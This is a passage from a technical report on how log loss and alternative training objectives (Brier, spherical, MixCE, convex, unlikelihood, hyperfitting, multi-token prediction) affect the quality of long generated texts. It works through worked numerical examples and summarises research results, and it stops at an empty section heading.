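Two made-up models show how log loss can favor the wrong model. Model A is perfect except on one prompt in 20,000, where it gives each token of the human text a hundredth of its true probability and produces gibberish. Model B is perfect except that at every token it has a 0.01% chance of starting a fabrication that no person would write.

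| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra log loss per token | 0.00023 | 0.00010 |
| D² at 1,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| D² at 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| Faulty texts at 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 63% |

Nearly every reader would prefer A, but log loss selects B. A human text of 10,000 tokens on A's bad prompt adds about 46,000 to A's total loss. Even averaged over 20,000 texts, that is 2.3 per text, compared with 1.0 for B. Log loss severely penalises a model for ruling out something people write. This protects variety, but it also lets a few texts that the model cannot handle outweigh its behaviour on all the others.

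Rohatgi and colleagues found two ways to make log loss more robust. If the model is learning from a larger "teacher" model, the trainer can mix a little of the teacher's probability into the model's own before taking the logarithm, which puts a limit on the penalty for any text. The trainer can also train several models on separate parts of the data and choose between them by a different criterion. Neither change removes the factor of H.

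They then prove that no loss made up of separate per-token terms can avoid this factor in the worst case, even with unlimited data. But the proof uses models with separate parameters at every position, and the best of these models has a squared error of only 2^−H. At 1,000 tokens, even a thousand times that error is far too small to notice. The proof therefore rules out a per-token loss with a better guarantee for every possible set of models, but per-token losses may still differ in how well they do on language. Whether there is a case with larger errors is an open question.

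A method that scores whole texts avoids the factor of H. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, compares candidates in pairs. For each pair, it computes the ratio of the probabilities the two candidates assign to a complete text and converts it to a number between −1 and 1, so no single text can count more than 1 against a candidate. For the two models above at 10,000 tokens, nearly every text counts 0.24 in favour of A and one in 20,000 counts 1 against it, so the estimator favours A by a wide margin.

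This is impractical for a large network, because the trainer has to search over every possible setting of both the candidate and its rival to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. Choosing among a few finished models is much easier. A developer with ten saved versions of a model could compare all 45 pairs using the probabilities the models already compute for each text.

Other efficient methods face limits too. Rohatgi and colleagues consider simple linear models and assume that learning parities with noise is hard. In this problem, a learner must find a hidden odd-or-even rule from examples, some of which have the wrong answer. Some cryptography relies on its difficulty. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can replace H with a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H, though a factor like √H might still be possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens,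 they also give a method that learns blocks of K tokens together and reduces the factor to H/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K.

These are all worst-case results. Log loss has a guarantee that does not depend on H if some candidate is close to human text by a stricter measure, χ² divergence. This measure becomes very large or infinite when the candidate gives far too little probability to things people write. Model A fails that condition. It is unknown whether real networks meet it, although the entropy drift in prose shows that their long texts differ from human ones.

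### Tests that look at k tokens at a time

Another way to get a guarantee is to require that the model's texts match human texts only in respects that some reasonably simple test can check, which may be all a trainer needs. Cao and Vempala take this approach with the yes-or-no tests described earlier. Each test is given a passage of human text and the k tokens that follow it, which come either from the same document or from the model. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns "yes" for the model's tokens and for the human ones, averaged over positions and documents.

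If the model's log loss per token exceeds the lowest possible value by x, no test on k tokens has an advantage above √(kx/2). In the earlier example of fabricated claims, x was 0.0005. For k = 100 the limit is 0.16, while the true share of 100-token passages that contain a new fabrication is about 0.05. For k = 10,000 the limit is above 1, which is no restriction because an advantage can't exceed 1.

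The main theorem requires only that a slightly larger network could not achieve a much lower loss. The loss does not have to be close to the lowest possible value. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that a test has advantage a. For example, the model breaks some rule in 20% of k-token blocks and people break it in 10%, so a = 0.1.
2. Build a new model by multiplying the probability of each rule-breaking block by e^−a and rescaling. In the example, rule-breaking falls from 20% to 18.4%. Cao and Vempala prove that a change of this kind lowers log loss by at least a²/4k per token.
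3. Show that a slightly larger network can carry out the change. It runs through every possible k-token continuation, applies the test to each, and adds up the adjusted probabilities to obtain those of the next token. The network reuses the same working memory for all of them, which keeps the increase in size small.
4. Conclude that if a model already has the lowest loss for its size, and the next size up would lower the loss by less than ε²/4k, no test of the given size has an advantage above ε.

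Loss cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of network sizes can be followed by a large improvement. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 460,000. The trainer picks a size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, so the guarantee holds with at least 90% probability. Nobody has to know what the tests are, and minimising log loss covers grammar, arithmetic and matching brackets all at once, provided a small enough network can check them.

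This is a strong reason to expect good local structure from log loss, but it depends on strong assumptions. The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Most current language models are transformers, which have direct access to earlier tokens. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the true distribution. In practice, training uses a finite sample, and the optimiser may not reach the minimum. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents a trainer would need. The network's size grows moderately with k, but its running time can grow exponentially.

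The most important limit for long texts is that Cao and Vempala's theorem covers only the k tokens after a passage of human-written text. They present it as an answer to error accumulation because the size of the network doesn't depend on the length of the document. But by token 5,000 of a generated report, the model is continuing thousands of tokens of its own writing. A difference of 0.01 in each 100-token window could add up to a complete difference over 10,000 tokens. Making k as large as the whole report would solve this in theory, but the running time would be exponential.

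### Coverage: whether a good text appears in N samples

Some users don't need every generated text to be good. In best-of-N sampling, the program generates N responses and keeps the one that scores highest on some test. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of 10,000-token drafts are free of fabrications. A set of 500 drafts would still include at least one clean draft about 97% of the time, but a person or program would have to find it.

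Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what log loss guarantees for best-of-N sampling. They draw a prompt and a response from the training distribution and divide the true probability of the response by the model's. If the ratio is N or more, the response is unlikely to appear in N samples from the model. The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the probability that the ratio is N or more, so smaller values are better. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling works well when this probability is small, and that it cannot work well otherwise.

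KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a few extreme texts can dominate it. Coverage counts the texts whose ratio is beyond the limit, however far beyond it is. If a model is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000 but gives each token of the correct response half its true probability on the last one, that prompt accounts for all of the KL divergence, while coverage counts at most one text in 1,000 as beyond the limit.

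| Length | KL divergence for the whole text | Cov_1000 | Upper limit on Cov_1000 from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 tokens | 6.9 | 0.001 | above 1, so no limit |

The last column uses a general inequality, Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Someone relying on KL divergence would conclude that best-of-N might fail completely on the longer texts, even though it would work on 99.9% of prompts.

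The same thing happens when a model learns from data. For one class of linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that any method that picks a model from the class can end up with a KL divergence of at least H/4n after n training texts. In such classes, the coverage of a model trained on log loss barely depends on H when the model has few parameters. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to length, while coverage did not change.

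Log loss has this effect because it penalizes poor coverage. If a model gives a training text less than 1/N of its true probability, the model's total log loss on that text exceeds the true distribution's by more than log N. A model that did this on many texts would have too high a loss for the trainer to choose it. This argument requires the class of models to contain the true distribution. If it doesn't, the coverage guarantee can depend on the best model's KL divergence, which may be large for long texts.

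The theorem also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss on the data. Ordinary training makes one pass through the data in small steps, and Chen and colleagues show that coverage can then worsen in proportion to the length of the text, even for linear models. In their setting, rescaling the steps so that a few difficult prompts do not dominate removes this dependence on length.

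However, the model with the lower log loss can have worse coverage, and so give worse best-of-N results. For example, two saved versions of a model might be tested on prompts that each have one correct answer. The early version gives the correct answer a probability of 20% on every prompt. The late version gives it a probability of 100% on 95% of prompts and one in a million on the rest.

| | Early version | Late version |
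|---|---|---|
| Average log loss on the correct answer | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Success with one sample | 20% | 95% |
| Success with 100 samples | almost 100% | 95% |

The late version has lower log loss and is better for someone who wants one answer, but the early version is better for someone who draws 100. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in the graph task. KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted success better when N was large. They also ran a tournament between saved versions, comparing the probabilities each gave to the same responses. The version selected this way did better with many samples than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

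Coverage of long texts is useful only if someone can recognise a good text. Tests can check computer code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. No comparable check exists for a 10,000-token report, where a single false sentence can be hard to find. Coverage also helps in a later stage of training that rewards good responses, because that training works only if the model already produces some good responses.

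### What accurate imitation leaves out

All these guarantees compare the model with its training texts. None of them implies that the model will be more accurate than those texts, since a perfect predictor also repeats their false claims. LeCun lists this among the weaknesses of language models, saying that "they mimic behaviors from the training set". This objection is separate from his argument about multiplying errors, and a model's ability to recover from mistakes does not answer it.

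A model trained with log loss can also generate false statements even when every training text is true. Kalai and colleagues made an argument of this kind about calibrated models, meaning models whose probabilities match how often things occur. In a corpus of true sentences that each give someone's birthday, 20% of the sentences might be about people whose birthdays appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard one in statistics, is that about 20% of new sentences from the same source will then be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus.

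A model with a low log loss on new text must give some probability to those sentences. If it only repeated birthdays from the corpus, it would give the new ones a probability of zero, and its log loss would be infinite. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in the corpus. Since the corpus has no information about which of these dates are correct, the model gets the lowest expected log loss by spreading that probability evenly over all 365. About 20% of the sentences sampled from the model give a birthday for someone new, and about 364 in 365 of those are wrong.

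This is consistent with the theorem of Foster and colleagues. With a million people, there are 365^1,000,000 possible sets of birthdays, and a class that is certain to contain the true one must include them all. The logarithm of that number is 5.9 million, so the theorem guarantees a D of 0.1 only after about 1.2 billion sentences, enough to repeat each person's birthday about 1,200 times. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call missing mass, in which even a model that generalises well fails to cover some responses because the data contain no information about them.

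The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model cannot work these out the way it can work out the sum of two numbers it has never seen together. It could avoid a false statement by writing that it does not know the date, but log loss does little to encourage this, because people who write biographies usually know the date or leave it out, and few write that they don't know it.

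The number of errors also rises with length. If a biography contains 50 facts and the model has to guess two of them, readers will usually find two errors, even if the text stays coherent. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation of GPT-4o's biographies, that the model ran out of facts it had learned.

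## Changing the per-token loss and how far it is driven down

Real models fall short of the best possible predictions, so a trainer might look for a loss that makes their errors less harmful. Strictly proper losses all have the same single optimum, the true probabilities, so choosing among them changes only which errors an imperfect model makes. Improper losses have a different optimum, and even a model that reached it would write differently from people. A trainer may want that, for example if having fewer odd sentences matters more than losing some variety.

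### Broad and narrow errors

Suppose that at every position people choose equally between two suitable words, and that a third option, which is junk, has a probability of 0.001. Two imperfect models might have these probabilities:

| | First word | Second word | Junk | KL divergence from truth to model | KL divergence from model to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
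| Broad model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow model | 0.979 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.27 | 0.59 |

Training on log loss reduces forward KL, the divergence from truth to model, averaged over human text. The second word makes up half of that text, and the penalty for the narrow model is 3.2 nats each time it appears, so log loss favours the broad model. Reverse KL is averaged over the model's own text. It favours the narrow model, because a fifth of the broad model's tokens are junk and the penalty for each is 5.3 nats.

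Over 100 independent tokens, the broad model writes about 20 junk tokens, and almost none of its texts are free of junk. The narrow model writes no junk in 90% of its texts, the same share as people. But it uses the second word only about twice in 100 tokens, while people use it 50 times, and 12% of its texts are just the first word repeated. Its entropy over 100 tokens is 10.6 nats, equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 40,000 texts, compared with about 10^30 for human text.

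The narrow model is therefore better for someone who wants one answer than for someone who draws many samples. The example probably makes the broad model look better than it is, since one junk token in a real text can derail everything after it.

### Brier and spherical scores

A different proper loss might seem a safe way to change which errors remain. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, tried two classic alternatives. Log loss is the only strictly proper loss that depends solely on the probability of what actually came next. The others need the whole distribution, which is impossible to compute over all possible texts but easy over a vocabulary. The researchers therefore applied them one token at a time. If p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the vocabulary,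 then

- the Brier loss is S − 2p;
- the spherical loss is −p/√S.

A model that minimised either loss exactly would match human text, as with log loss. However, summing either loss over the tokens of a text does not give a divergence between whole texts, and Rohatgi and colleagues' worst-case barrier for per-token losses also applies to both.

The narrow model in the example does worse than the broad model on both losses. Its Brier loss exceeds the minimum by 0.46, compared with 0.06 for the broad model, and its spherical loss by 0.20, compared with 0.04. The main difference from log loss is that a model trained on either loss can drop rare tokens with almost no penalty. Shao, Meng and colleagues give an example with 100 options, in which one has a probability of 90.1% and the other 99 have 0.1% each. A model that gives the first option 100% has an infinite log loss, but its Brier loss is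 only 0.01 above the minimum and its spherical loss is less than 0.0001 above.

When the researchers trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and ended with the best scores on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical loss and then the Brier loss. One likely reason is that log loss gives a large gradient when the correct token has a low probability, while the Brier loss gives a gradient proportional to that probability. If a new model gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens, the gradient on the correct token's score is about 16,000 times smaller under the Brier loss, though optimisers that enlarge small updates make up part of the difference. The training settings also came from earlier work with log loss and may not have suited the alternatives.

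The results improved when the researchers used the alternatives only for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. On English-to-German translation, scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier loss and 28.1 with the spherical loss. The gains were larger when they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 instructions with responses. The 7-billion-parameter model's average BLEU score over four translation tasks rose from 17.6 to about 21 with either loss.

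During fine-tuning of the translation model, log loss on the test texts got clearly worse while BLEU improved, so the two measures can disagree even when every loss involved has the same optimum. The most relevant result for long texts comes from a separate test with open-ended questions, where the alternative losses helped most with reasoning and extracting information, but the version trained on log loss was better at writing and role-play.

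### Mixing forward and reverse cross-entropy

A trainer who would rather have the narrow model can add the reverse direction to the loss. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, define a mixture with weight η between 0 and 1:

−η × E_P[log Q(x)] − (1 − η) × E_Q[log P(x)].

Here P(x) is the human probability of a text x and Q(x) is the model's. E_P averages over human texts, so the first part is ordinary log loss. E_Q averages over the model's texts, so the second part penalizes texts that people would be unlikely to write. On its own, the second part would lead the model to produce only the text people are most likely to write. In the three-option example, the mixture favours the narrow model when η is below about 0.54.

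The difficulty is that nobody knows P, the probability people would give to a text the model has just written. Zhang and colleagues replace log P with P, which lets them rewrite the average over model texts as an average over human texts, weighted by the model's probability for each. They then replace the probability of the whole text, which is far too small to use, with that of each token. The result is the ordinary log loss update for each token, multiplied by

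η + (1 − η) × q,

where q is the model's probability for that token. Tokens that surprise the model count less. The method needs no generated text and takes no more computation than log loss.

These replacements change the loss considerably. They give the same update as a weighted combination of log loss and "one minus the probability of the actual token", the improper loss from the start of the report. If people write "yes" 70% of the time, this combined loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 77% at η = 0.5 and 93% at η = 0.1. The approximation is also much weaker than the exact mixture, since it favours the narrow model only when η is below about 0.09. Tests on artificial languages with a known P are consistent with this. In a language with 50 words, the average error in the next-word probabilities was 0.00430 with log loss, 0.00394 with the exact mixture and 0.00429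 with the approximation.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on 50,000 texts each from Wikipedia, web text and stories. The models continued 50-token openings for up to 512 tokens, sampling from their raw probabilities. For the largest model (774 million parameters) on Wikipedia, training with the mixture instead of log loss raised MAUVE, the measure of resemblance to human text, from 0.75 to 0.95. It also worsened perplexity (the exponential of log loss) on held-out text from 18.2 to 23.4. People comparing pairs of continuations preferred the mixture's 135 times and log loss's 85 times on Wikipedia, and the result on web text was similar. On stories they had no clear preference (111 to 119).

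Most of the advantage disappeared with truncated sampling. With well-chosen top-p settings, log loss reached a MAUVE of 0.96 on Wikipedia and the mixture reached 0.97. The model trained with the mixture needed almost no truncation (p = 0.99, against 0.87 for log loss), so it seems to have learned during training what truncation otherwise does afterward. Its lead was also larger when outputs could be longer. But MAUVE is sensitive to length and unfinished endings, and the differences shrank in comparisons of equal-length fragments. Greedy generation, which always takes the most likely token, still fell into loops.

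### Convex losses

A trainer can replace the logarithm in the loss instead of adding a term that sharpens the distribution. *Beyond MLE* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) considers losses of the form −f(Q(x)), where Q(x) is the model's probability of a complete text x and f increases with that probability. The logarithm flattens out as probability grows, so it rewards spreading probability over several good texts. The paper proves that if f is convex, never getting less steep as it rises, the optimum gives all the probability to the single most likely text.

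Such a loss is nearly useless for training directly, because its updates are scaled by the probability of the whole text, which is close to zero at the start of training. The researchers instead use −Q(x)^(k/T), where T is the number of tokens. Compared with log loss, this gives more weight to texts to which the model already assigns high probability, and k controls how much more.

If all texts have the same length T, and k is below T, a short calculation shows that the optimum is proportional to P(x)^(1/(1 − k/T)). With k = 5, the exponent is 1.33 for a 20-token sentence but only 1.005 for a 1,000-token report. So the sharpening that helps with sentences almost disappears for long texts, unless the trainer raises k with the length.

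Shao, Ma and colleagues designed the loss for translation and summaries, where users usually want one good output. On English-to-German translation, greedy generation improved from 26.5 to 26.9 BLEU. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable, improved from 27.6 to 27.8. The largest gains, more than 9 points, came from models that predict every word of a sentence at once. Log loss works poorly for these models because they tend to mix parts of different valid translations.

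They also tested LLaMA on the same tasks and from the same baseline as the Brier and spherical study. The table gives average BLEU scores over the four translation tasks.

| Fine-tuning loss | Optimum | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | true probabilities | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Convex | sharper than the truth | 19.4 | 21.8 |
| Brier | true probabilities | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Spherical | true probabilities | 21.0 | 22.1 |

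The two alternatives with the same optimum as log loss gained more than the one with a sharper optimum, so a change in the optimum cannot fully explain the gains. These losses and the MixCE approximation all reduce the influence of words or texts to which the model assigns very low probability. That may help when such words are mostly noise, or when the model is too small to learn them. The gains were smaller with the larger model. These results do not show that the losses improve long open-ended text, where rare words are often names and specific details.

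### Unlikelihood training against repetition

Greedy generation often falls into loops, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, add a penalty aimed at exactly this fault. At each position they list the tokens that have already appeared in the context, leaving out the correct next token. The loss is then

−log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c)),

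where the sum runs over every token c on the list, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A repeated token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. (A trainer could put toxic words on the list instead.)

People repeat words too, so the penalty makes the loss improper. Suppose a writer repeats an earlier name half the time and uses one new word otherwise. With α = 1, predicting the name with 33% probability minimizes the loss, even though its true probability is 50%. The lower prediction may still bring the generated text closer to human text, because models repeat themselves too much. In Welleck and colleagues' tests, the top prediction of a model trained on log loss had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word.

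The researchers trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles. They also tried a second stage, in which the model continued the openings of real texts and the loss penalized repeated phrases in its continuations. The table shows results for greedy continuations of 100 words.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 26.9 |
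| Log loss, then penalty on generated text | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The second stage took only 1,500 updates and did more than the per-token penalty alone. Human ratings followed the same order. People preferred the model with only the per-token penalty to the log loss model 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant. With both penalties the figure was 82%, though a comparison with ordinary top-p sampling gave only 59%, again not significant. (A small group of language researchers favoured the new method more strongly, at 83%.)

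The per-token penalty also changes the scores of tokens that are neither correct nor on the list, and *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* works out how. With α = 1 and one repeated token on the list, the update raises all those scores if the repeated token has a probability above 0.5. The main criticism in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) is that this extra probability can go to irrelevant tokens. In a long text, the penalty could therefore stop the repetition but make the text lose its thread.

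Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute the problem to the training texts, having found that models repeated themselves more when those texts contained more repetition. They argue that several remedies, including unlikelihood training, work because they penalize repetition in the training data. They report that penalizing it still matters for larger models and after instruction tuning.

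### Training to near-zero loss on 2,000 texts

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced repetition without a new loss formula. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, they kept training finished models with log loss on a tiny dataset until the training loss was almost zero. They call this hyperfitting. It would normally count as a clear case of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on anything else.

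The models trained for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. Each passage has only one continuation, so a model that reaches zero loss must give each next token a probability of 100%. Log loss is still proper here, but the distribution it fits is now just those 2,000 texts, with no uncertainty about the next token. In practice, this pushes the model toward the same kind of all-or-nothing distribution as a convex loss.

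To test long generation, the researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and had them continue until the text was 256 tokens long. Three people compared each continuation with the original. The table gives the percentage of judgments in which they preferred the model's version or called it equally good.

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, top-p sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy | Perplexity on the 32-token openings |
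|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 | 245 → 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 34 → 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 36 → 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | – | 52.4 | 29 → 255 |

At 128 tokens, the hyperfitted 7B and 8B models did about as well as the originals with top-p sampling, and they did better only at 256. Hyperfitting changes the model's probabilities. Sampling makes a loop less likely at each step, but a longer text has more steps at which a loop can start.

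Copying does not explain the improvement. Fewer than 2% of the texts shared more than 10 consecutive tokens with the training passages, although the longest match was 40 tokens. Ratings hardly changed when the researchers blocked the models from continuing any five-token match. The choice of training data had a large and puzzling effect. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41% after training on fiction, 51% after Wikipedia and 66% after news, and the model trained on news did best even on fiction. Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the model's top predictions.

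The models lost some knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B dropped about 6 percentage points and DeepSeek about 1. The human ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because the raters chose between continuations without checking facts, and a fluent continuation of a news story could be entirely invented.

### Why hyperfitting reduces repetition

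Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to a very low loss teaches a model to put a suitable token first, an idea they call top-rank encouragement. At a moderate loss, a model can give the actual next token a reasonable probability and still rank a worse token above it. At near-zero loss, wrong tokens get almost no probability.

*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding et al., 2026) looked for the mechanism in several small models. It first compared a hyperfitted TinyLlama with the original at a temperature of 0.59, which gave both the same average entropy. Repeats made up 60% of the two-word sequences in the original's output, against 14% in the hyperfitted model's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because temperature never changes which token is most likely and so cannot fix greedy loops. In a more informative comparison, the hyperfitted models had a MAUVE of 0.83, against 0.68 for min-p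 sampling from the originals.

They then checked which tokens hyperfitting had promoted. The hyperfitted model's top choice differed from the original's at 43% of positions. In one set of 256 generated tokens, 13% had not been among the original model's ten most likely. Giving the 500 most promoted tokens a fixed bonus in the original model made repetition worse at every strength the researchers tried, so the promotions must depend on the context rather than favour the same words everywhere. The largest internal changes were in the model's last layer.

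Carlsson and colleagues also found that hyperfitting reduced repetitive patterns in a model that generates images, and took this as strong evidence that repetition in human language does not cause the loops. That conclusion conflicts with the explanation of Li, Lan and colleagues. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because neighbouring parts of an image often look alike, so image data are very repetitive too.

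The effect was more reliable in some models than in others. Li, Ding and colleagues trained for 260 passes through the data instead of 20, yet hyperfitting all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B only reduced repeated two-word sequences from 66% to 65%. Training small add-on weights in the last five layers of the same model reduced them to 21%, so the failure seems to depend on how the training was done. Full hyperfitting on news did raise the same model's share of distinct tokens, from 37% to 78%. Llama 3.2 3B used varied vocabulary after hyperfitting on fiction, but its MAUVE was only 0.27, which suggests that its text was still not much like human writing.

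### Held-out loss as a guide to long texts

On the full 256-token passages, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 13 to 103 after hyperfitting, an increase of about 2.1 nats per token. This can happen without making greedy text worse. Suppose a model's top choice matches the human token half the time. Before hyperfitting, it gives the human token a probability of 80% when its top choice matches and 1% when it doesn't, for a perplexity of 11. Afterwards, those probabilities are 98% and 0.01%, for a perplexity of 101. If the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same, both versions write the same greedy text.

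Real hyperfitting also changes the ranking of tokens, but the example is consistent with one of Li, Ding and colleagues' measurements. As their TinyLlama's perplexity on held-out text rose sharply, how often its top choice differed from the human token stayed fairly stable. Much of the extra loss seems to come from overconfidence, which can greatly increase log loss without changing what greedy generation produces.

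The theorems on log loss are consistent with this, because they imply nothing about the quality of a model that diverges greatly from human text. For example, a model that always gave the same excellent answer to each question would be very far from the human distribution, but most people asking for one answer would be happy with it.

The higher loss is a reason for caution when drawing many samples. Carlsson and colleagues expect that even ordinary sampling from a hyperfitted model may give nearly the same text every time, so 100 attempts at a hard problem might be little better than one. The model's probabilities would also be a poor measure of its uncertainty.

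Held-out loss also doesn't always reflect the quality of generated text. In the unlikelihood experiments, two models had almost the same perplexity (25.6 and 25.4), but one repeated itself three times as often as the other. A developer who used held-out loss to decide when to stop training would never have found hyperfitting, because that loss rose from the start. To choose between such models, a developer has to generate texts at the intended length with the intended sampling method and score them.

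## Changing what the model has to predict

All the losses in the previous section score a prediction of the next token. A trainer can also have the model predict something further ahead, such as the next four tokens or a summary of the rest of the text. The main argument for this comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, in which models trained with the ordinary loss fail to learn the simple solution to a small path-finding task.

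### The star-graph task

A star graph has a central node with several separate paths leading out of it. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of links, followed by a start (the centre) and a goal (the end of one path), and has to write out the path between them. For example:

- links: 31→40, 12→8, 5→31, 22→17, 12→5, 8→22
- start 12, goal 40
- answer: 12, 5, 31, 40

The model has a choice only at the first step, where two links leave node 12 and it must go to 5 rather than 8. Each later node on the path has only one link leading onward.

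With teacher forcing, node 5 is already in the context when the model predicts node 31, so the model can find the link that starts with 5 and copy the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

Models learn the cheat quickly, and after that only the first node provides a training signal. To predict it, the model has to work backwards from the goal, from 40 to 31 and from 31 to 5. Getting only one of these lookups right is no better than chance, so the loss does not fall gradually as the model approaches the right method. With ten candidate rules for each step of a five-step path, training would have to find one combination out of 100,000.

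A model that uses the cheat and guesses the first node has a log loss of 0.69 on that node and 0 on the others, or 0.23 per predicted node in the example. A model that plans the path has a loss of 0. Log loss therefore ranks the two models correctly, but training does not find the better one, although the theorems about log loss assume that it does.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2, a smaller transformer and Mamba (a different kind of network) on 200,000 graphs. The models learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. This failure differs from error accumulation because the model goes wrong at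 the first step.

The researchers then removed the cheat by replacing the answer in the model's context with filler tokens. In this "teacherless" training, the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The easiest node to find is the one just before the goal, which takes a single lookup, and each node the model learns makes the one before it easier. Measurements during training showed that the models did learn later nodes first. However, teacherless training worked only on some of the easier graphs. On most graphs, the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently.

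Reversing the answer worked better. When the models had to write the path from goal to start, ordinary next-token training succeeded, even for small models trained from scratch.

### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novel might open with a conflict, reveal a character's past halfway through and use that past to resolve the conflict. The author had to decide on the past first. A model trained on the novel has already seen the conflict and the past when it predicts the resolution, so it can learn to deduce the resolution without learning that the past needed planning. They expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings, but they did not test this.

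The graph task has one correct answer, which the prompt fully determines, whereas many openings can lead to a good story. A model can pick an opening and then find a continuation that fits it. Much non-fiction also states its plan early, in a title, summary or first paragraph, which helps in the same way as reversing the path. A model that reasons before answering could write the path backwards in its notes.

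The experiment shows that next-token training can fail to teach a model a simple rule that requires looking ahead, but it gives no evidence about how much of ordinary prose depends on such rules.

### Multi-token prediction

Teacherless generation is unsuitable for prose, because the model predicts every token without seeing the ones it has already written. Multi-token prediction is more practical. Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta applied it to modern language models in 2024. The model keeps its ordinary next-token prediction and gains extra output layers, called heads, that predict later tokens from the same context. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, writes the loss as

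L = L_next + λ × (L₁ + ... + L_K) / K.

L_next is the ordinary log loss. L₁ is the log loss for the token after the next one, L₂ for the one after that, and so on, up to K extra tokens. The weight λ sets how much the extra predictions count.

Suppose the context is again "So long and thanks for" and the continuation is "all the fish". From this context alone, the main head predicts "all", the first extra head predicts "the", and the second predicts "fish". If the three correct tokens receive probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.10, their losses are 0.82, 0.92 and 2.30. The mean loss of the two extra heads is 1.61, so with λ = 0.5 the total is 0.82 + 0.5 × 1.61 = 1.63.

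The extra loss terms in multi-token prediction do not change the optimum for the main head, which is still to give the next token its true probability. Multi-token prediction might help an imperfect model keep a plot consistent, because human texts usually have consistent plots, but it does not train the model to be more accurate or more civil than its training texts.

Training a model to predict one extra token can be enough for it to solve short star graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-million-parameter model on half a million graphs, each with two paths of five nodes. Accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training and rose to 100% when the model was trained to predict one additional token. The model still wrote its answers one token at a time, using only the main head.

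They explain this by analyzing a two-layer network on an even smaller graph, with only one node between the start and the goal. The extra head has to predict the goal, which is already in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend to it. The second layer then only has to find the link that leads to the goal. With next-token training, both layers have to learn their parts from one shared signal, and neither part is useful without the other.

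Longer paths are harder to learn. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues tested two-path graphs with path lengths of 6 and 8 in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). Models that predicted one extra token fit the training graphs but failed on new ones, and even four extra tokens were not enough for the longer graph. A likely reason is that the extra predictions did not reach close enough to the goal to make the first lookup easy. The same problem would be far worse in a report whose opening depends on a conclusion 5,000 tokens later.

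### Other ways to predict later tokens

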